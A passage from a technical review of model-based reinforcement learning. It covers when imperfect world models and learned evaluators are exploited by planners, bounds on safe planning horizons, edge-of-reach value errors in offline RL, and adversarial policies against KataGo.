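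Restricting the planner to policies whose value is close to the best doesn't help, because the set of all such policies still contains an open set. Restricting it to almost deterministic policies fails for the same reason.

However, a model can count as exploitable even if the reversal is tiny or involves two policies that the planner would never choose. The model can even rank the truly best policy first, in which case there is no regret. For rewards, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what matters for a planner. It starts from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hackable only if optimizing it gives a policy that is worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

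### Can a bad evaluator imitate a bad world model?

Any exploitation of a world model can be rewritten as reward hacking with perfect predictions. In such a case, policy $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under the false model, although $\pi$ is truly better. We can define a new reward for each state and action as how often $\pi'$ takes that action in that state in the real world, minus how often $\pi$ does, with later visits discounted. Policy $\pi'$ earns more of this reward than $\pi$ in the real world, so planning with an accurate world model and this reward as the evaluator leads to the same wrong choice. We therefore can't tell from the choice alone whether the world model or the evaluator was at fault.

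The reverse construction can fail. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing button A in any state, and the learned reward is 1 for pressing button B. The learned reward ranks always pressing B above always pressing A. With the true reward, no error in the world model could produce that ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on the state.

Rewards and world models also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe but imperfect stand-in always exists. It treats some unequal policies as equal or some equal ones as unequal, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

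For world models, a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns it in only one of the states, and one never earns anything. Every world model ranks the three in the same, correct order, so no model is both imperfect and safe. Because no model in this example is exploitable, it is poor evidence that finite lists are more dangerous for world models than for rewards. When a safe imperfect model exists is still an open question.

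### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when large ones are impossible. Let $\tau$ be the tolerance, measured in units of the largest reward for one step. A reversal counts only if the real world prefers one policy by more than $\tau$ and the world model prefers the other by more than $\tau$. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\tau$, so at least one of them must exceed $\tau$. Setting the limit of Lobel and Parr equal to $\tau$, with perfect rewards, and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

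$$
h_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2} .
$$

For a tolerance of 1 this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

| Transition error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 322 |

A model has to become about a hundred times more accurate for the safe horizon to grow tenfold. With the common discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a tolerance of 1 requires a transition error of about one in 9,800. The formula can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the reversal can be exactly as large as the formula allows. This happens when a world model swaps the effects of two actions, one that keeps the program in a rewarded state and one that leaves that state with probability $\delta$.

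The formula leaves out evaluator error, but Lobel and Parr's limit includes it, so we can use their limit to compare transition errors with reward errors. At an effective horizon of 11, a transition error of 0.01 can do as much damage as a reward error of about 0.09, which is about nine times as large. At a horizon of 101, a transition error of 0.0001 can do as much damage as a reward error of about 0.01, which is about 99 times as large.

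### Learned rewards as a separate source of error

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the lemma for worlds without randomness, with prediction error measured as a distance. It studies systems like DreamerV3, which train a policy on simulated rollouts. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state. The proof requires the world, the reward and the policy to be smooth. When two states are a distance of 1 apart, the policy's actions differ by at most $L_\pi$. When the states or actions differ by 1, the reward changes by at most $L_r$ and the next state by at most $L_f$.

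A gap between the real and the predicted state then grows by a factor of at most $g = L_f(1+L_\pi)$ per step, and the error in a policy's predicted return is at most

$$
h\,\varepsilon_r \;+\; h\,\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma g}\;\varepsilon_s ,
$$

provided that $\gamma g$ is below 1. The reward term is the same as before. In the prediction term, $1/(1-\gamma g)$ has replaced one factor of $h$. If gaps persist without growing, $g$ is 1 and the squared horizon returns. If they halve at every step, the factor is only about 2, because the world itself damps old errors. Where gaps grow quickly, as they can in collisions, the result gives no limit at all.

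Timor and colleagues compared this limit with the actual error in 525 small test problems. The error never exceeded the limit but was usually far below it. The median ratio of limit to error was about 29 on a family of standard linear control problems and about 286 on a set of artificial ones.

A developer with a fixed budget can use the formula to decide how to split it between data on transitions and data on rewards. Suppose that the prediction error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the number of samples $N$, and the reward error as $N^{-\beta}$. At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the limit by the same amount whichever kind of data it buys, which implies

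$$
\frac{\text{spending on transition data}}{\text{spending on reward data}} \;=\; \frac{\alpha \times \text{prediction term}}{\beta \times \text{reward term}} .
$$

To estimate the exponents, Timor and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an artificial world. They found that $\alpha$ was about 0.11 and $\beta$ about 0.96. Ten times more data therefore cut the reward error by 89% but the prediction error by only 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. With these exponents, a large enough budget goes mostly to transition data, and the prediction term still accounts for most of the remaining limit.

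The exponents would differ for other worlds and networks, and the smoothness constants make the recommended split unreliable. On 30 linear control problems, the median recommendation had about 2,000 times too many transition samples per reward sample. When Timor and colleagues replaced these constants with measurements of how sensitive the return is to each error, the recommended ratio was typically within about 6% of the best one on nonlinear test cases. Taking these measurements requires running the policy in many slightly altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

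*On Training in Imagination* also analyses noisy rewards, and in this analysis evaluator errors look much less serious. It covers REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts a policy towards actions that were followed by high returns. If each reward has independent random noise that averages zero, the policy still moves in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the remaining variation. Inconsistent human raters might produce such noise.

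A learned reward model generally makes the same error every time it scores the same state and action. Timor and colleagues treat this case separately and show that averaging over more rollouts can't remove this bias. If some actions get too much reward, training steers the policy towards them. A search over plans can do harm even when the noise is drawn independently each time and averages zero, because the search tends to pick plans whose scores are too high by chance (the winner's curse).

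### Adding a learned value function

Many planners use a value function to score the end of a rollout, but none of these formulas includes it. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that does. Its system, JOWA, learned 15 Atari games from recorded play, using one network as both world model and value function. When JOWA plans, it looks $H$ steps ahead, considers only the actions that the value function rates highest, and scores the last state with the same function.

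Let $\varepsilon_Q$ be the error of the value function, and let $L_Q$ be the most that its output can change when the state moves a distance of 1. The error in a plan's score is then at most

$$
\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_r \;+\; \left(\frac{\gamma-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,L_r + \gamma^H L_Q\right)\varepsilon_s \;+\; \gamma^H \varepsilon_Q .
$$

(The theorem as printed has $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ where this version has $L_r$ and $L_Q$, but the preceding lines of the proof lead to the version here.) With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the weights are:

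| Steps ahead | Reward error | State error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | $0.99L_r + 0.98L_Q$ | 0.98 |
| 20 | 18.2 | $17.2L_r + 0.82L_Q$ | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63.4 | $62.4L_r + 0.37L_Q$ | 0.37 |

A longer search reduces the influence of the value function's errors only slowly, but it quickly increases the influence of reward errors. The product $L_Q\varepsilon_s$ depends on both the prediction model and the value function, so a small prediction error does much more harm if the value function is steep than if it is flat.

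Cheng and colleagues also derived a condition under which planning has a smaller upper bound on error than using the value function alone. With perfect state predictions and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value error must be at least 100 times the one-step reward error, regardless of search length. A ratio that large is plausible because a value adds up many rewards. The condition only compares upper bounds, so planning may still help when the condition isn't met.

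The formula understates the effect of the world model's state errors. It takes $\varepsilon_s$ as the largest error at any step of the rollout, so the weight of the state error grows no faster than that of the reward error. If state errors build up as the model uses its own predictions as inputs, $\varepsilon_s$ itself rises with the length of the search. Timor and colleagues derive this growth step by step, but the weights in the table don't include it.

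### Planning less far ahead on purpose

If prediction errors do more damage over long horizons, a planner may do better by giving the distant future less weight than its designer does. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that this can happen when the world model is learned from limited data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares the problem to overfitting in ordinary machine learning. A planner with many policies to choose from can fit chance errors in its world model, much as a flexible model can fit noise in its training data.

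Let $h$ be the effective horizon of the real task and $k$ the shorter one that the planner uses. If the largest reward is 1 and the world model rests on $n$ samples of each action in each state, the regret is, with probability $1-p$, at most

$$
(h-k) \;+\; 2k^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_k|}{p}} .
$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_k|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $k$ under some world model. Ignoring later rewards adds at most $h-k$ to the regret. The rest of the bound limits the regret from prediction errors and grows with the square of $k$. Shortening the horizon from 100 to 10 can add as much as 90 points of regret from ignored rewards, but it cuts the prediction-error term by a factor of at least 100.

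The number of policies that could be optimal also falls as the horizon shortens. At the shortest horizon, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best under every world model. For random worlds with ten states and two actions, which allow 1,024 deterministic policies, Arumugam and colleagues estimated that the number rose gradually with the horizon to only about 20.

They then tested planning itself in worlds of this kind, with models built from 5 to 50 recorded sequences of ten random steps. An intermediate horizon worked best, and the best horizon grew with the amount of data. The formula gives much shorter horizons. With fewer than 50,000 samples, its horizon ignores the future entirely, and it reaches the full horizon only above 900,000.

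Planning with some probability of random actions gave almost the same pattern. The randomness makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors, and an intermediate amount worked best. Arumugam and colleagues proved a rule that covers both methods. If a planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its regret is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best in the set, plus twice the largest error the model makes on any policy in the set. A smaller set reduces exploitation of the model's errors but increases the risk of search failure.

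A model may be accurate in some states and poor in others, so a single horizon may not suit a whole task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly errors accumulate around each state and sets the horizon there accordingly. The method learned good policies from less experience than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

A planner that shortens its horizon by lowering the discount factor gives up later rewards. TD-MPC2 keeps an estimate of those rewards, but this makes it rely more on its value function.

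### Possible harm and actual harm

Worst-case limits have an advantage over average accuracy because they hold for whichever plan the search selects. But applying them requires knowing the largest error anywhere, and developers can usually measure only the average error from test data. Timor and colleagues used average squared errors on test data instead of the largest error when they measured how errors fall with more data.

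Even a known worst-case error is a poor guide to the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares four models of a world with three states, at a discount factor of 0.9:

| Transition error | Largest reversal the theory permits | Largest actual reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.58 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 7.83 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |

The least accurate model produced a much smaller reversal than the model with an error of 0.64. The model with an error of 0.40 produced no reversal, but only because it rates all policies equally and so can't help choose between them.

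The same problem affects comparisons between the world model and the evaluator. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, and both the transition error and the reward error are 0.01. By Lobel and Parr's formula, the transition error alone could distort a plan's value by 50 points, and the reward error alone by only 1. But if the world model confuses only states that are equally valuable, its errors don't distort the plan's value. (Talvitie's bound allows for this, since it counts only errors in the reward.) If the reward model also overrates every step of the chosen plan by 0.01, it causes all of the disappointment, even though its largest possible effect is about one-fiftieth of the world model's. To learn which error caused the disappointment in a particular planner, researchers have to replace one of its components and run it again.

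## Planners given the environment's true dynamics

In a benchmark, the world model is usually the easiest component to replace because the environment is a simulator. Researchers can use it to make the predictions and leave the rest of the system unchanged, which papers call planning with oracle dynamics. If prediction error causes a failure, this substitution should fix it. It largely did in the ball-in-a-cup task, where Lutter and colleagues had learned only the dynamics.

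Systems that also learn a value function can fail when given the true dynamics. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance collapsed on most tasks when a family of leading offline methods was given the true dynamics.

### Training on short rollouts

Like DreamerV3, these methods do their searching during training, which works as follows:

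1. Train a world model on the fixed dataset.
2. Pick states from the dataset and let the current policy act in the world model for $k$ steps from each one.
3. Mix these simulated steps with the real ones.
4. Update the value function on the mixture, and adjust the policy towards actions that the value function rates highly.
5. Go back to step 2.

The value function here, written $Q(s,a)$, rates an action in a state. If action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the update, much as in Q-learning, is

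$$
Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),
$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the current policy would take next.

Designers keep the rollout length $k$ small to limit how much prediction errors build up. Sims and colleagues used one or five steps on tasks that can last 1,000 steps. Methods such as MOPO and MOBILE also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the world model is uncertain. Under the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalty is zero and these methods all become the same procedure.

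The tasks come from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which a program learns to make simulated bodies run or hop. A score of 100 matches an expert. The datasets differ in who recorded them: a half-trained policy ("medium"), a policy at many stages of its training ("mixed"), or a half-trained policy and an expert together ("medium-expert"). Each entry gives MOBILE's score with its learned world model, followed by the score with the true dynamics:

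| Body | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5, although HalfCheetah hardly changed on two of its three.

Switching to the true dynamics also removed the penalty, so the result does not show that accurate predictions do harm. When Sims and colleagues kept the learned world model and removed only the penalty, training also failed. The penalty had been preventing a failure that can occur even when predictions are perfect.

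### Values that training never corrects

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the ends of the rollouts. An update corrects the value of $s$ and uses the value of $s'$ as part of the target. The last state of a rollout appears only as $s'$, so that rollout never corrects its value. This is usually harmless because the same state appears before the end of another rollout, which corrects its value.

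Some states are so far from the data that rollouts can reach them only on their last step. Suppose the dataset covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, each action moves the program by at most 1, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout can get as far as 15, but it can pass 14 only on its fifth step, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach". The program uses their values to update other states, but it never corrects those values, however many rollouts it collects.

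These uncorrected values are arbitrary, like those of the border squares in Borderworld, and some will be too high. The policy then shifts towards the states with the most inflated values, and the updates pass the error back along the rollout, shrinking it by only a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Since one network produces all the values, raising the estimates for ordinary states can also raise those for states at the edge, and the two sets of estimates can push each other up without limit.

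The size of the estimates supports this explanation over model exploitation. With a learned world model and no penalty, the estimates rose above $10^{10}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that large would be correct only if rewards were around $10^8$ per step. The rewards the program collected in the world model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, both averaged 3.96.

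Sims and colleagues then built a small test in which they could correct the values directly. A point moves around a plane, and each action is added to its position. The program trained with the true dynamics on rollouts of 10 steps, although the full task lasted 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds. After that, the policy began moving toward places with inflated values, and from about round 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. It ended up moving to an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the reward.

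A second run used correct values instead of learned ones, but only at edge-of-reach states. These made up 0.4% of the states that came up in training, and with their values corrected, the program learned the task. Both runs had perfect predictions, so only the evaluator can account for the difference.

### Repairing the values instead of the predictions

Outside a toy problem, nobody has the correct values to put in. Sims and colleagues propose a practical substitute called Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and puts the lowest of their estimates into every target:

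$$
Q^{n}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{i}\, Q^{i}(s', \pi(s')) .
$$

Where the value functions are well trained, they give similar estimates, so taking the minimum changes little. At edge-of-reach states their estimates differ, so the minimum is much lower than a typical estimate and the policy is less likely to go there. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the value functions from becoming too similar. RAVL uses no penalty for uncertain dynamics on the D4RL tasks.

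On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with a learned world model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. Once the values were under control, removing every prediction error gained about two points. Some individual datasets changed more, with Walker2d gaining 15 points on the medium data and losing 12 on medium-expert. Sims and colleagues also readjusted one of RAVL's settings for the runs with true dynamics, so a two-point gap is too small to read much into. The gap is still tiny compared with the collapse of the unprotected procedure, which happened with both learned and true dynamics.

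Penalties on the world model worked, even if the world model was not the main problem, because they suppressed value errors by accident. A world model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so the penalty made the route to those states less attractive. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These moderate correlations wouldn't establish this explanation alone, but the collapse that follows when the penalty disappears also supports it.

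Sims and colleagues note that these results come from tasks whose dynamics are easy to learn, and they expect a mix of value errors and prediction errors where the world model is worse. On a harder benchmark that uses camera images, RAVL did better with the dynamics penalty left on. The fault they found also depends on training values with rollouts that stop before the task ends, since full-length rollouts would leave no edge-of-reach states.

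Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested that last point with learned world models. Their system has no penalty. It trains 100 world models and continues a rollout until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and on some tasks at least 512. The average score on twelve D4RL datasets was 80.1. With a stricter limit that ended rollouts much sooner, the average fell to 22.5, and the value estimates rose far above the returns the policy actually earned.

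In rollouts this long, the final value has little weight, less than 1% after 512 steps if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The rest of the estimate comes from predicted rewards, so the method depends on good predictions. Without a rescaling step that Ni and colleagues built into their networks, the predicted states grew uncontrollably after about ten steps. On a set of maze tasks with many contacts, which are hard to model, their system averaged 28.8, while the best competing method with a world model reached 64.9. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off between biased values and errors in the dynamics.

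### Small gains when values are already accurate

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the true dynamics to programs that learn online. Value expansion estimates a value in the same way as the score of a plan, from a rollout of $H$ steps and the value of its last state. Critic expansion uses this estimate as a better target for the value function. Actor expansion uses it to train the policy, by calculating how a small change in the policy would alter the whole rollout.

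One study tested horizons of up to 30 steps on five control tasks, using a learned world model and then the simulator for each task. The learning curves with the model and the simulator were very similar. Most of the benefit came from the first few steps, and going beyond five steps brought little or no further benefit, even with the simulator, where no prediction errors can accumulate.

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) combined the results across tasks and extended the study. With critic expansion, exact dynamics raised final performance by at most about 20%. With actor expansion, exact dynamics did not improve final performance, and programs with a learned model learned slightly faster. In four small versions of Atari games, critic expansion with exact dynamics brought no benefit at any horizon. Retrace, which reuses recorded sequences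 of real steps and needs no world model, did about as well as critic expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

Palenicek and colleagues tested possible reasons for this pattern. Longer rollouts make the targets more variable, but the pattern persisted when they removed the randomness from the policy or averaged 30 rollouts for each target. It also persisted when they changed the discount factor on one task. Their most informative finding is that the average target was nearly the same at every horizon. The value function was already accurate on average, so there was little error for better predictions to correct.

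With actor expansion, exact dynamics can be harder to optimize through than learned ones. This method computes the policy gradient through every step of the rollout, and the gradient can become enormous over many steps. On HalfCheetah, this happened from a horizon of 3 with the simulator, but only from 20 with the learned model.

The 2023 study concluded that "the bottleneck lies elsewhere", but the experiment can't identify where. The evaluator did not necessarily cause the remaining shortfall, since the average targets were about right. The program may have collected unhelpful experience, or its networks may need many updates to learn. Palenicek and colleagues left out methods that train on simulated steps as if they were real, because they thought those methods would obviously benefit from a perfect model. Sims and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong for short rollouts from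 a fixed dataset.

### How to read a substitution

If a failure persists with the true dynamics, prediction error was not necessary for it. If the failure disappears, prediction error was necessary, but an evaluator error may have been necessary too. In the racing example, the experiment would make the world model appear responsible for all 40 points, which came from both components together. In Talvitie's Shooter game, true dynamics would have fixed the planner, but changing the reward model was also enough.

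A small gain from a perfect world model can also be misleading, because a bad evaluator can reduce the benefit of accurate predictions. In the earlier worked example, where the evaluator hugely overrated one plan in a thousand, a perfect world model added only about 0.3 to the chosen plan's true worth. It would have added about 0.6 if the evaluator had already been repaired.

Researchers need four runs to measure how prediction errors and evaluator errors interact, pairing both learned and true dynamics with both the learned and the true evaluator. The true evaluator is difficult to obtain because, even if the rules of the task provide a reward function, the true value of a state depends on everything the policy does afterwards. Sims and colleagues could supply correct values in their toy problem, but they ran it only with true dynamics. Their D4RL results come closer to covering all four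 runs, with RAVL in place of the true evaluator, and in those results the values matter far more than the predictions.

If the world model is used in training, replacing it with the true simulator also changes the training data, and therefore the value function and policy that the program learns. Their errors will differ too, so the comparison is no longer between good and bad predictions for the same evaluator.

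A cleaner test is to train with the learned world model, then freeze the evaluator and use the simulator only when the program chooses its actions, as some studies of image-based planners do. This test is still imperfect because an evaluator that has learned to score predicted states, like the reward model that worked best in Shooter, may do worse on real ones.

### Go, where the model is exact

Board games avoid most of these difficulties because a program can have the exact rules during both training and play. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, searches a tree of moves using a learned network. One output of the network identifies promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo uses the rules to compute the exact board position after any sequence of moves.

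KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, according to a report by 观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Professionals had generally lost heavily to KataGo even with that handicap.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beats KataGo without a handicap but loses to human amateurs. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version made KataGo pass too soon when KataGo played without search, and a simple rule about passing stopped that. They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more robust attack, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

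The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds and captures KataGo's ring of stones. A human beginner could see the danger. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

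The rules do not determine the opponent's moves, and KataGo's search assumes an opponent much like itself. If the opponent plays differently, that is not a prediction error in the sense relevant here, because the rules alone fix the result of every position under perfect play. A player in a winning position who keeps finding winning moves will win against any opponent. KataGo can therefore lose from a winning position only by misjudging a position or by failing to examine the right moves.

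More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. KataGo's search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The attacker won all of 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is well beyond human strength. In 50 games each, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also report that an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's design is based, won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

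These numbers do not show how much of the failure comes from evaluation and how much from search. An exhaustive search would find the capture no matter how bad the value estimates were, and a network that evaluated the threat correctly would need little search. KataGo's search also uses the network to choose which moves to explore, so it neglects moves that the network underrates.

There is some direct evidence that the network is at fault. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, which determines whether the ring is complete. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer but differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Training against the attack changed those channels much as breaking the ring did.

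### Defences that stop only known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it began to win again with a slight variation on the same attack.

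*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. The other was a new Go program based on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network does. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's network might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups.

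The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The figures for the May 2023 network come from Wang and colleagues. Those for the December 2023 network come from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of its later experiments.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
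| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. Every defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. More search almost completely stopped that attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

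Most of the new attacks still captured a ring, with changes to its size or the stones inside it that hardly matter to a human player. In a different kind of attack, on the December 2023 network, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than that of the ring attacks as KataGo searched more.

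The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, the training method that all these programs share. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same tendencies and weaknesses, so it may seldom reach positions that would expose errors in its value estimates. KataGo trained with the exact rules, but they could correct its estimates only for positions that came up in its games.

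## Search that inflates a learned value function

When a program plans while it learns, its search determines what training data it collects, and therefore which value estimates that data can correct. Chang and colleagues studied this effect by adding a planner to MR.Q, which normally acts from a learned policy, and removing the same planner from TD-MPC2. The two systems have similar networks and training objectives, and each learns a world model, a policy and a value function. But MR.Q uses its world model only during training, to shape the compressed state descriptions that its value function takes as input.

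### The same planner in two systems

The planner was TD-MPC2's version of MPPI, which runs six rounds of search before each action. Each round scores 512 three-step plans, 24 of them drawn from the policy, and uses the best 64 to guide the next round of sampling.

Chang and colleagues compared the systems on 17 simulated control tasks, 12 from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and five from Gym. They measured two kinds of error:

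- Dynamics error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the real next state over three steps, with both states in compressed form. For this test, MR.Q's encoder got the same final layer as TD-MPC2's, which put the errors on a similar scale.
- Unroll error is the difference between the planner's score for a three-step rollout and the return that the agent really earns. It combines errors in the dynamics, the rewards and the final value.

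Here are five of the tasks, with MR.Q's figure first and TD-MPC2's second:

| Task | Dynamics error (×10⁻⁵) | Unroll error | Change in score from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 3.2 / 4.9 | 2.3 / 3.4 | −174 / +40 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 41.2 | −757 / +234 |
| Walker, run | 3.0 / 4.4 | 12.5 / 12.2 | −263 / +158 |
| Dog, stand | 8.6 / 4.4 | 15.5 / 3.7 | −238 / −349 |
| Walker2d (Gym) | 2.5 / 3.3 | 36.6 / 43.6 | −5,870 / −1,963 |

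MR.Q had a smaller dynamics error than TD-MPC2 on 13 of the 17 tasks and a smaller unroll error on 11, yet search lowered its score on 16. TD-MPC2 gained from search on 11 of the 12 DMC tasks but lost on four of the five Gym tasks. Despite their similar accuracy, search therefore affected the two systems in opposite ways, but mainly on DMC, since it usually hurt both on Gym.

### How the values become inflated

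Both systems train the value function $Q$ with the same kind of update as the offline methods that Sims and colleagues tested, so the target includes the value of the action that the policy would take next. When the program acts by search, it may never take that action, and then it has no data on where the action leads. If $Q$ overrates the action, the update copies the error into the value of the earlier state. Training also moves the policy towards actions that $Q$ rates highly, including overrated ones. A program that acted from its policy would try those actions and collect data showing that they earn less than $Q$ predicts.

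*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a map of six states, two of them end points whose value estimates are wrong. When a planner that looks one step ahead starts on the left, it goes to the better end point and earns 10. It never visits the other end point, so its value estimate for that point stays wrong. When the planner starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse end point.

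The program could avoid the mismatch by using the planner's next action in the target, but each of the 256 samples in a training batch would then need its own search.

To check for inflation, Chang and colleagues took 50 states from each trained agent's runs, reset the simulator to each one, and ran the agent to the end of the episode 100 times. MR.Q with search overestimated its returns in nearly every task. The inflation was smallest in Gym's Ant, the only task where search had helped. TD-MPC2's estimates were generally more accurate, except in the five tasks where search had lowered its score.

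This match is weaker evidence than it looks because Chang and colleagues report inflation as a percentage of the true return. If search lowers the return for some other reason, the percentage rises even if the value estimate stays the same.

Lin and colleagues had already found inflated values in TD-MPC2, measured against the returns of its policy rather than those of its planner. The overestimate was 15% for a simple hopping body with four controls, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61. On the humanoid task, the error grew at a nearly constant rate over two million steps of training when the search looked one step ahead, but grew faster at first and then slowed when it looked three steps ahead.

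### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' remedy, MRS.Q, keeps the planner but trains ten value functions. It uses the lowest of their estimates in the training targets and in the final value of every plan. As in RAVL, taking the minimum mainly lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

The next table gives average scores after a million steps. On Gym, a score of 1 matches TD3, an older method without a world model. The other columns give points divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench simulates a humanoid robot, with or without hands.

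| System | Gym | DMC | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MRS.Q with two value functions | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

MRS.Q differs from MR.Q with search in several smaller ways, such as adding no random noise to its actions. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the number of value functions. Cutting that number from ten to two lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but only 0.04 on DMC. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation is less severe on DMC because its rewards are frequent and its episodes never end early. Even with ten value functions, adding search slightly lowered MR.Q's score on DMC.

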